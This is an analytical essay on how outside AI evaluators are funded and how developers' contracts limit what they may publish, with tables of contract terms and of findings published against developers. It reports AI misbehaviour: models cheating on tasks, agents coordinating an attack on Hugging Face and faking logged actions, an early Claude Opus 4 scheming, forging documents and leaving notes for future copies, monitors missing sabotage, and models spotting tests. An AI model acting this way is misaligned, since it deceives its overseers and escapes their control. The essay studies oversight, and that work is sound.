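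People move between donors and developers too. Fortune (2025) reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Joe Carlsmith writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude.

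Open Philanthropy had rules for conflicts of interest. Staff who investigated grants had to update a list of their close relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and might have to hand a decision to someone else. Staff also couldn't trade shares in companies on a restricted list. But the published summary of these rules deals with staff, and Open Philanthropy didn't mention Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic when it described its first grant to Apollo. Adding a sentence about the investment to announcements of grants like this one would fix the omission.

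An evaluator can also own shares itself. Epoch discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most.

### The money still to come

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, their pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, more than five times what Coefficient has ever given away. Other employees also plan large gifts, although nobody can force them to follow through.

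Some of this money could go to the organizations that check Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's latest safety policy, has pointed out that employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company.

METR bans gifts from developers' employees, but some of the employees' money may still reach it. Transformer expects Anthropic employees to give through advisers such as Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, and METR lists both among its supporters. If an employee gave to a pooled fund and the fund's managers then chose to support METR, the gift would arguably not be "at the direction of" the employee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and METR may already have an agreement with the funds. If not, it could ask them to keep such gifts out of its grants.

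Smith reports that Anthropic executives favor Coefficient and that it will probably become one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both claims may be true now, but they will be harder to believe if Anthropic's staff become Coefficient's largest donors.

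Donations that come from AI shares also rise and fall with the industry. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a crash in AI shares would cut the budget for outside scrutiny just when the need for it grew. The need could grow because developers might spend less on safety after a crash. Evaluators could protect themselves by building reserves in good years and keeping them out of AI stocks.

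### The developers' own fund

Developers also give money to evaluators through the AI Safety Fund, a charity-like pool. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund it when it began in late 2023, as did Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The fund has totaled a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Forum, which represents the developers, took over. In December 2025 the Forum announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, picked from over 100 proposals. Apollo, FAR.AI and SecureBio received grants.

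These grants are awkward for two of the three recipients. Apollo's published rules forbid other grants from organizations it evaluates, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paid into this fund. Apollo could reply that a shared pool differs from a single developer's grant, or that it accepted the money before it published its rules in November 2025. FAR.AI's 10% cap includes money from charities acting for developers, so FAR.AI should probably count its grant toward the cap.

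Pooling the money makes it harder for one developer to reward a lenient evaluator, but the developers still share an interest in mild findings, and their own industry body now manages the pool. The risk seems modest because the grants average less than half a million dollars and pay for research projects, not verdicts on particular models. Apollo's project, for example, was to build monitors that detect scheming in AI agents. The same arrangement would be much more worrying if it paid for safety reviews of the developers themselves.

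### Are donors making evaluators gentle?

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, quotes a forum user who expects donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

Neither complaint includes an example of a donor softening an evaluator's report. PauseAI is a protest group that doesn't test models, and Coefficient could have many reasons for not funding it. METR has taken money from Schmidt Sciences and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and it still judged Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate.

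A bias could also favor one developer over another. If an evaluator's donors and their friends own Anthropic shares, the evaluator might be lenient with Anthropic and unusually tough on OpenAI. Readers could look for this by comparing how an evaluator treats the same flaw in each company's models, but few evaluators test several companies' models with the same access and publish the results.

Groupthink is harder to detect. Many people at evaluators share a worldview, and often a social circle, with people at Anthropic, so they may find Anthropic's assumptions reasonable without any donor asking them to. Coefficient acknowledged part of the problem in an October 2025 post, where it conceded that it held a large share of AI safety philanthropy and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. New donors will help less if they ask Coefficient where to give.

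### Are donors rewarding alarm?

Other critics have the opposite worry, that a donor who gives because it fears a catastrophe may lose interest if its grantee finds little danger. An evaluator that expects this has a reason to publish frightening results and withhold reassuring ones. Smith writes that Coefficient's links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, have made it a target for people in the industry who think safety fears are overstated.

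FAR.AI's fundraising illustrates the concern. In early 2026, Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, directed $500,000 to FAR.AI's work on manipulation. The charity's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) justifies the grant by citing FAR.AI's finding that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. This alarming finding probably helped FAR.AI raise the money. It was also useful, because Google then cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

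Donors who worry about AI also fund groups that reach less worrying conclusions. METR reached a fairly reassuring conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol and still raised large sums in the same half-year. Coefficient funds Epoch, which takes no position on whether AI progress is good and whose staff disagree on the question.

The choice of topics is a more plausible source of bias than the wording of reports. If donors pay mainly for tests of catastrophic risks, evaluators will publish mainly about those risks, and the public may get a gloomier picture than a broader set of studies would give, even if every report is accurate. An evaluator could reduce this problem by announcing its tests in advance and publishing all the results, including the unremarkable ones.

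### Many donors and few conditions

METR argues that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. This is plausible, because an evaluator with a $10 million budget and 20 equal donors would lose $500,000 if one of them left in anger, and it could probably survive that.

But donors may be less separate than they look. Moskovitz's money reaches grantees through Coefficient and, in 2026, also through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn gives to Epoch both directly and through that fund. An evaluator that lists Moskovitz, Tallinn and Coefficient as donors has fewer independent sources of income than it has donors. It should add together the money from donors who would probably react to a report in the same way, as it should with developers.

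Unrestricted funding also helps by letting an evaluator choose its own questions, though the donor can still decline to give again. METR says gifts made to it through the donation website every.org arrive in batches and unrestricted, so those donors can't pay for one test and forbid another. More than 90% of Coefficient's money for Epoch was also general support.

Tallinn's use of advisers puts some distance between him and the recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of the twelve advisers. The twelve worked in three groups, including one on fairness and one on freedom, which should bring in people who care about more than catastrophe. But Tallinn decides how much weight each adviser gets, so he still has control.

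### What governments pay for

A government can fund testing on a scale few donors would match. The UK AI Security Institute has a far larger staff than METR or Apollo, and no developer can cut its budget over a harsh report.

Public money doesn't guarantee access. Founders Pledge points out that developers work with the British and American institutes voluntarily, so the institutes also need the developers' goodwill. Laws can change this. The European AI Office was due to gain binding powers over frontier AI on August 2, 2026. In June, President Trump ordered the US government to test frontier models for hacking ability before release, with up to 30 days of early access.

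Governments also support private evaluators. METR lists the UK institute among its funders, without giving an amount. The two often test the same models, so this funding is relevant to readers who treat their reports as separate opinions.

METR also has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR says the contract provides a small part of its total income, so it could afford to lose it. The work may give METR some influence over how a regulator judges the companies METR tests. Developers might then be more reluctant to refuse METR access, but they could also see METR as less neutral.

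Some government testing relies on private gifts. The $500,000 for FAR.AI paid for evaluations it was developing for the European AI Office, and Founders Pledge gave $200,000 to another nonprofit, Apart Research, for similar work. According to Founders Pledge, the office lacked the capacity to do this work itself. Donors can fill such gaps quickly, but they then help decide which risks a public regulator can measure.

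### When governments change their priorities

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. A government may be trying to attract investment from AI companies, or buying their models for its departments, and a harsh report could embarrass ministers as much as the developer. An institute funded entirely by that government has no other funder to fall back on.

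Governments can also change their priorities. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. This shows how easily a government can redefine what it wants tested, though it doesn't prove that the work got worse. Founders Pledge says that political support for Britain's institute has weakened under the current government. The organization gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and media work to defend the country's AI safety institutions.

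Berger says the government institutes have also struggled to keep staff. He runs a large private donor organization, so he has some interest in arguing that governments need help, but his claim is plausible given how much developers pay. If a government cut an institute's budget for even one year, its specialists could leave for AI companies, and restoring the money later might not bring them back. A levy on developers could make the budget steadier, though a government could also abolish the levy.

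## Who decides what is published

An evaluator's right to publish depends on its contract with the developer, which can be restrictive even if the evaluator refuses the developer's money. METR takes no cash from OpenAI, but OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could post it. FAR.AI charges developers but has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish.

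METR's terms also vary from job to job, even though no developer pays for any of the work, so knowing who paid for an evaluation isn't enough to know who controlled the text. OpenAI could review the whole text on Sol, while the companies in the Frontier Risk Report could only hold back their non-public evidence.

### From free publication to silence

Suppose an evaluator tests the software a company uses to monitor its AI agents. The evaluator plants 40 acts of sabotage, and the monitor misses 12 because it skips parts of long logs. The table uses this invented finding to compare the terms an evaluator might work under, from the strongest publication right to the weakest.

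| Term | What the developer may do | What the public might read |
|---|---|---|
| Free publication | Reply afterwards, like anyone else | The monitor missed 12 of 40 attempts because it skips parts of long logs |
| Fact-checking | Read the draft and point out errors, which the evaluator may or may not correct | The same, perhaps with a note that the company has since updated the monitor |
| Redaction of confidential facts | Remove particular facts, such as how the monitor works | The monitor missed 12 of 40 attempts, for a reason the company asked the evaluator to withhold |
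| Approval of the whole text | Block the report, or demand any change in return for approval | The full finding, a milder version or nothing |
| Silence | Keep everything private | Nothing, unless the developer describes the test itself |

Evaluators lose the most freedom to publish bad news when developers go from redacting facts to approving the whole text. Redactions may remove an evaluator's reasons for judging that a monitor isn't good enough, but the evaluator can still publish that judgment. If the developer must approve the whole text, it can remove the judgment too.

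Redaction can still mislead readers, even when every remaining sentence is true. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might stop its release. The model answered correctly anyway, which suggests that it doesn't underperform on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. Without that figure, the result would look much more reassuring. OpenAI didn't hide the figure, and its playbook repeats it.

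A single contract can combine several of these terms. Transluce is due to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behavior. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, even if they behave worst.

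### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in November 2025. Under one excerpt, an evaluator that wants to publish its results must submit the text for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit the review to those grounds. It also sets no deadline, so an evaluator couldn't publish if OpenAI never answered.

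OpenAI's nondisclosure terms cover what an evaluator discovers for itself, as well as what the company tells it. OpenAI counts the outputs of its non-public models as confidential, along with any work the evaluator produces using those models.

A model is "non-public" if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the date the evaluator wants to publish. A result can therefore stop being confidential when the model is released. But the definition also covers particular versions and snapshots of a model, and OpenAI doesn't release the versions without safeguards, so results from those would still need approval after the launch. SecureBio did publish what the railfree version of Sol could do, so OpenAI doesn't always block such results.

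Another excerpt is less restrictive. Most information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets stay protected as long as they remain secret. The evaluator doesn't need approval for noncommercial research on the publicly available version. It may also disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as it tries to limit the disclosure.

The excerpts probably come from different contracts, since they call the outside party by different names, so some evaluators may not have these exceptions. The two-year limit is also less helpful than it looks, because OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in under a year. By the time an evaluator could reveal a flaw in an unreleased version, few people would still be using the model.

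### What OpenAI could have blocked on Sol

METR disclosed OpenAI's right of approval in the first lines of its report on Sol. In a footnote, it added that the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

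The contract gave OpenAI more power than the informal understanding did. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that was already public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR's reassuring conclusion about automated AI research relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If METR had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same scores, OpenAI could have blocked it unless the scores were already public, leaving readers with three estimates that METR didn't trust.

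A right like this can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators do 100 evaluations and reach an alarming conclusion in 20 of them. If developers block half of the alarming reports, the public sees 90 reports, of which 10 are alarming. The share of alarming conclusions then appears to be 11% instead of 20%.

OpenAI let METR publish some unflattering material. METR's report mentions internal incidents that OpenAI had told it about, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. However, METR found the incidents partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught the misbehavior and been willing to share it. The informal understanding would face a harder test if METR concluded from confidential evidence that OpenAI should not release a model.

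It's also odd that OpenAI's communications team took part, since its job is to look after the company's image. The team may only have been checking which facts OpenAI had already announced, or coordinating the timing. But if a review is meant to catch trade secrets, lawyers and technical staff could do it without the communications team.

OpenAI had to approve the footnote in which METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, and it is mildly encouraging that OpenAI allowed it. METR defends the arrangement. It thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property, and it supports trying this kind of evaluation now, without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship.

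### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It first gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI private reports on their own models. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control over the public report.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A company that disliked these conclusions could withhold the evidence about its own systems, but it couldn't change METR's judgment.

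The companies could also withdraw without being named. This probably made it easier to persuade four competitors to join before they knew what METR would find. But readers can't rule out that another company joined and then left because it disliked the findings, and the companies that stay in such a process may be the ones with the least to hide.

The right to leave could also give a company some influence over the wording. If it could still withdraw after METR had written a draft, it might hint that it would leave unless METR softened a sentence. This is weaker than a veto, because METR could still publish its findings on the other companies. But METR would lose a quarter of its participants, and the company might be less willing to join next time.

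METR also wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim to protect its working relationships. This can happen even when a company has no contractual power over what is published. METR later admitted something similar in its Hugging Face report.

How much this matters depends on what METR left out. Omitting a needlessly harsh remark about a company's managers matters little compared with omitting a fact that would have changed a reader's view of the company's safeguards. Without repeating the claims, an evaluator could help readers judge by reporting how many it left out for this reason and whether any affected a conclusion.

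Omissions matter more when officials rely on the published text. After the Hugging Face incident, the US congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release logs. OpenAI referred him to METR's investigation, among other sources. Casar wrote back that this was insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. An evaluator's report can be a useful guide to such logs, but a lawmaker who has only the report can't see what the evaluator or the company left out.

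### What employees tell evaluators

Apollo Research negotiated more explicit protection for the four months it will spend inside OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

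OpenAI may not redact a finding because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can cite that rule in a dispute. But OpenAI will rarely need to give that reason, because almost any bad news about an unreleased model contains something confidential. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is probably more useful, since a developer that removes too much will end up with a report full of complaints about missing evidence.

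Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an engineer's faulty memory or an offhand remark. But employees are the people most likely to know about problems that don't show up in test results, and OpenAI has little reason to confirm embarrassing information. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

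Employees may also be unsure how much they are allowed to tell an evaluator. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI announced on October 9, 2026, that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for breaking policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not give more specific reasons.

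Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public statements. A company is entitled to punish an employee who leaks its secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But if employees think they could be fired for speaking honestly with an evaluator, they will say less. The evaluator's right to publish can't make up for this, because the evaluator won't have the information that employees withhold.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access. AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety program falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

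### Why developers want control

Developers have some good reasons to restrict what evaluators publish. An evaluator may learn how a company trains its models or what it plans to release, which would be useful to competitors. If developers couldn't trust evaluators to keep this information secret, they would probably give them only the access that any customer can buy.

An evaluator that insists on free publication may learn much less. METR says the deep access behind its Frontier Risk Report let it draw a conclusion about risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. A redacted report based on internal evidence can be more useful than an uncensored one based on the public version of a model. This justifies keeping the evidence secret, but it doesn't explain why a developer should also control the conclusion.

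Security is another good reason to delay publishing some details. An evaluator that finds a prompt that gets a model to help with cyberattacks shouldn't publish the prompt itself while it still works. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for "responsible disclosure periods".

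Security researchers, including OpenAI's, follow a similar practice when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets no strict timeline for publication, but it lets OpenAI go public without the software maker's permission in several situations, for example if attackers are already using the flaw or the maker hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence" after receiving notice. The published excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with evaluators give them no equivalent right, and it would be fair for evaluators to ask for one.

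A deadline is especially important for AI because some flaws have no quick fix. A programmer can often repair a faulty line of code in a few days, but a tendency to deceive users may persist through many rounds of training. An evaluator that had to wait for a complete fix might not be able to publish until the developer had replaced the model. A better rule would let the developer delay publication of an attack's details for a fixed period, but let the evaluator report immediately that a serious weakness exists.

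Evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that a developer could use in training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it. In principle, an evaluator could then test a model without either side seeing what the other wanted to hide. This would remove one reason for developers to control evaluators so closely, though the two sides would still have to agree on who could publish the score.

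### How evaluators can show readers their terms

An evaluator first needs permission to discuss its contract. OpenAI's published terms make the agreement confidential, so an evaluator that signed them without an exception might be unable to tell readers that OpenAI had approved its text. Apollo Research negotiated rights to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the pilot.

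Publishing the terms before the work begins lets readers compare the final report with what the evaluator promised. Transluce announced its terms about three weeks before its staff were due to start. Announcing a report also makes its absence easier to notice. Apollo has promised two reports on OpenAI, and if only one appears, people will ask what happened to the other.

The report should state who saw the draft, what they had the right to change, and what they did change. METR's note on Sol covers all of this in a few sentences. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluation reports describe several things, including the claim being tested, the tasks, the model, the budget and the checks for cheating, but not who reviewed or approved the text, which would take one line to add. Transluce plans to document its working conditions in its final report using AEF-1, the evaluators' shared standard.

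Redactions should be visible where they occur. If an evaluator deletes a paragraph without marking the gap, readers can't tell that anything is missing. A short marker could show roughly how much the developer removed and why, for example "two results withheld to protect a security measure". The evaluator could add whether the omission makes its conclusion look stronger or weaker than it is. Transluce has also promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

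Someone other than the developer's managers could also read the full version. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over redactions. The committee could notice if OpenAI's managers had removed something only because it was embarrassing. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governing structure, so a government institute or another evaluator would be more independent.

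Evaluators' own rules can make it harder for outsiders to notice a blocked report. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and warns that even confirming that METR has no access to something can reveal information. These precautions are sensible for people who hold several competitors' secrets, but they mean a journalist who suspects a developer of blocking a report can't learn much by asking METR's staff. The evaluator's contract therefore has to give it the right to say that a report was blocked.

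## What evaluators have published against developers' interests

A contract shows what a developer could have blocked, but not how often evaluators publish bad news. The table lists the clearest cases from 2025 and 2026 where they did. Evaluators that rely mostly on donors come first, then those that charge developers, then a government institute.

| Evaluator and finding | Who paid | Who published it | When | What the developer did next |
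|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: too little time to test OpenAI's o3 fully | Donors | METR | On release day, April 2025 | OpenAI kept inviting METR to test its models |
| METR: Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 may miss misbehavior | Donors | METR | Weeks after release | Anthropic revised its report during the review |
| METR: Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate | Donors | METR | Months after release | Anthropic planned to correct a claim about its staff survey |
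| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often | Donors | METR, with OpenAI's approval | On the day of the limited release | OpenAI summarized the finding and offered an explanation |
| METR and Redwood: how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Donors, plus free model use from OpenAI | METR and Redwood | About six weeks after the attack | OpenAI published its own report |
| METR: Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold | Donors | METR, with redactions | About three months after Anthropic's report | Anthropic had just told investors it might soon cross it |
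| FAR.AI: Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence | Mostly donors | FAR.AI | After release | Google sharply reduced the behavior |
| Apollo: advice not to release an early Claude Opus 4 | Not disclosed | Anthropic | On the final version's release day, May 2025 | Anthropic released a later version |
| Apollo: weaknesses in monitors for coding agents | Not disclosed | Apollo | After release | OpenAI accepted Apollo's help with fixes |
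| Irregular: models attacked real targets during its tests | Developers | Its customers, then Irregular | August 2026, after the customers' disclosures | Anthropic searched its records, and OpenAI promised to review outside testing |
| UK AI Security Institute: misconduct by Claude Mythos 5 | UK government | The institute | A week after it noticed, with more in October 2026 | Anthropic published its own assessment |

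METR also reported new vulnerabilities in the internal systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

### METR's disagreements with developers

The oldest METR case in the table is its complaint about o3. METR reported that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple supporting software, so more work might have shown o3 to be more capable. It also caught o3 cheating on some tasks. OpenAI still let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before release fourteen months later.

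Pre-release tests are still short. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days. METR drafted the summary of that evaluation, Anthropic edited it, and the agreed text appeared in Anthropic's system card, so the evaluator and the developer can both be said to have published a finding.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain more serious disagreements. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. It agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. But it thought Anthropic's tests might have missed misbehavior, because the model could have recognized it was being tested and behaved better than usual. METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests hadn't caught, and suspected there was more.

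In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's argument that the same model couldn't automate scientific research. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to be much use, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.

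Five of the 16 gave other answers at first. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR called this statement inaccurate because it learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also warned that employees might feel pressure to sound reassuring in a direct conversation, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard.

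Anthropic planned to correct a statement that METR had complained about in its review, so METR wrote a second version without the complaint. It published both and recommended the original to readers. If it had published only the second, readers would not have known about Anthropic's mistake.

Both reviews came out after the model's release. METR started the second on March 6 and published it on May 8, by which time the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating research. METR relied partly on this experience, and would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. If METR had done its review before the release, it might therefore have disagreed with Anthropic when that could still have affected the decision.

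### A threshold and a stock market listing

METR's November 2026 review concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve about twice as fast as they did before AI was doing much of the research, and AI is a plausible reason for the speed-up. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two.

METR also read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

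METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra went further and judged that Anthropic did seem to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the review, hadn't seen the unredacted report and was giving her own opinion. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

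This finding may not have hurt Anthropic. Investors may like to hear that AI has doubled the company's pace, and its chief executive had already described the speed-up in September as his main worry. Anthropic did sound surer in public than in private, which is embarrassing, but it let METR publish that comparison even though it had the right to redact non-public information.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's wider assessment. METR quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. He wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none.

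Anthropic's power over METR's text seems to have shrunk during the year. In May, Anthropic could veto the whole review, and METR said it wanted to limit developers to redactions in future. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic still had a veto over their October review, although it redacted nothing. For the two November reports, METR mentions only a right to redact.

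### The Hugging Face findings

METR's account of the Hugging Face attack was more plainly embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Developers rely on transcripts to find out what their agents did, but METR also found that agents had faked some of the actions recorded in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed.

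But METR agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the attack or how it planned to prevent another, so it criticized the agents' behavior in detail but said much less about the decisions of the people in charge. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) presents the attack as a warning about AI labs in general, which spreads the blame beyond OpenAI.

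### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo gave the harshest verdict in the table. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates when doing so would help it reach a goal. The model tried to write self-spreading computer viruses, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

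Anthropic published this advice in its system card when it released the final version. It agreed that the early version could deceive people strategically, and blamed a flaw that made that version too willing to follow harmful instructions, which it said it had largely fixed. It added that Apollo's scenarios were often extreme and that it had noticed bugs in the tests. Anthropic hadn't repeated Apollo's tests on newer versions, so it relied on its own tests to conclude that the final version was safer.

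The episode is some evidence that an evaluator that charges developers can still give them very bad news. The evidence is stronger if Anthropic paid for this test, but neither Anthropic nor Apollo seems to have said whether it did. Apollo was also still a nonprofit at the time.

Publishing Apollo's advice was less damaging to Anthropic than it might seem, because the public would never use the early version and Anthropic could describe the problem and its solution together. Publishing a warning from Apollo about the model Anthropic was about to sell would have been much harder.

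Apollo's published results from 2026 are milder. Its findings on GPT-5.5, for example, were fairly reassuring. Its reports on the monitors in Claude Code and Codex were more critical, but Apollo sells a competing monitor.

In September 2026, Apollo Research criticized the usual method of outside testing, arguing that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident because the behavior arose much earlier in development. The criticism is awkward for developers that cite such tests as reassurance, and for Apollo, which runs them. But it also supports Apollo's case for longer work inside developers, which Apollo agreed to do at OpenAI two months later.

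### Irregular's account of its own tests

In late July 2026, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute each found that AI agents had gone after real targets during hacking tests, but the two evaluators reported their incidents very differently. Irregular's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery.

Irregular had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had left them connected by mistake. In one test, a made-up company's name matched a real web address. Some models attacked the real site, took login details and got into a production database. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three developers compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests.

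Anthropic told the public on July 30, and OpenAI followed on August 4. Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later in August. The company explains that it waited for all the relevant customers to comment first, out of respect for their processes. It admits that its staff failed to notice the matching name, and promises closer monitoring, more manual review and a paper on safer testing.

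The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* covers the reaction to Irregular's post. Irregular hadn't said how many incidents there were, and it discussed only one of the three that Anthropic had described. It gave no dates for its fixes and named nobody responsible for them. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that no outside reader could prove anything in the post wrong. Irregular had claimed that the cases were not "materially separate incidents" because they came from one scenario. Woodward objected that several incidents can share a cause.

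One complaint seems unfair. The Record wrote that Irregular hadn't said whether it had notified the outside organizations affected, but at least the current version of the post says Irregular made sure they were told.

Irregular did publish a rate of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, but readers can't turn this into a count without the number of simulations. It could mean fewer than 10 incidents in 100,000 simulations, or fewer than 100 in a million. Anthropic's first review gave more useful figures, which work out to about one incident in 47,000 runs. Anthropic later searched a larger set of transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as serious.

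Irregular also wrote that the incident showed nothing particularly notable about any specific model, because most frontier models could easily have broken into such a poorly protected site. This may be right, but it's also what Irregular's customers would want readers to believe.

Irregular mentions, without complaint, that it usually has to finish its tests in 48 to 72 hours. METR had warned readers that it had little time to test o3. Irregular may need less time because it can rerun tests it has already built, but any complaint would also be about its own customers. Tight deadlines may also have contributed to Irregular's mistakes, a possibility it doesn't discuss.

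### The UK institute's account

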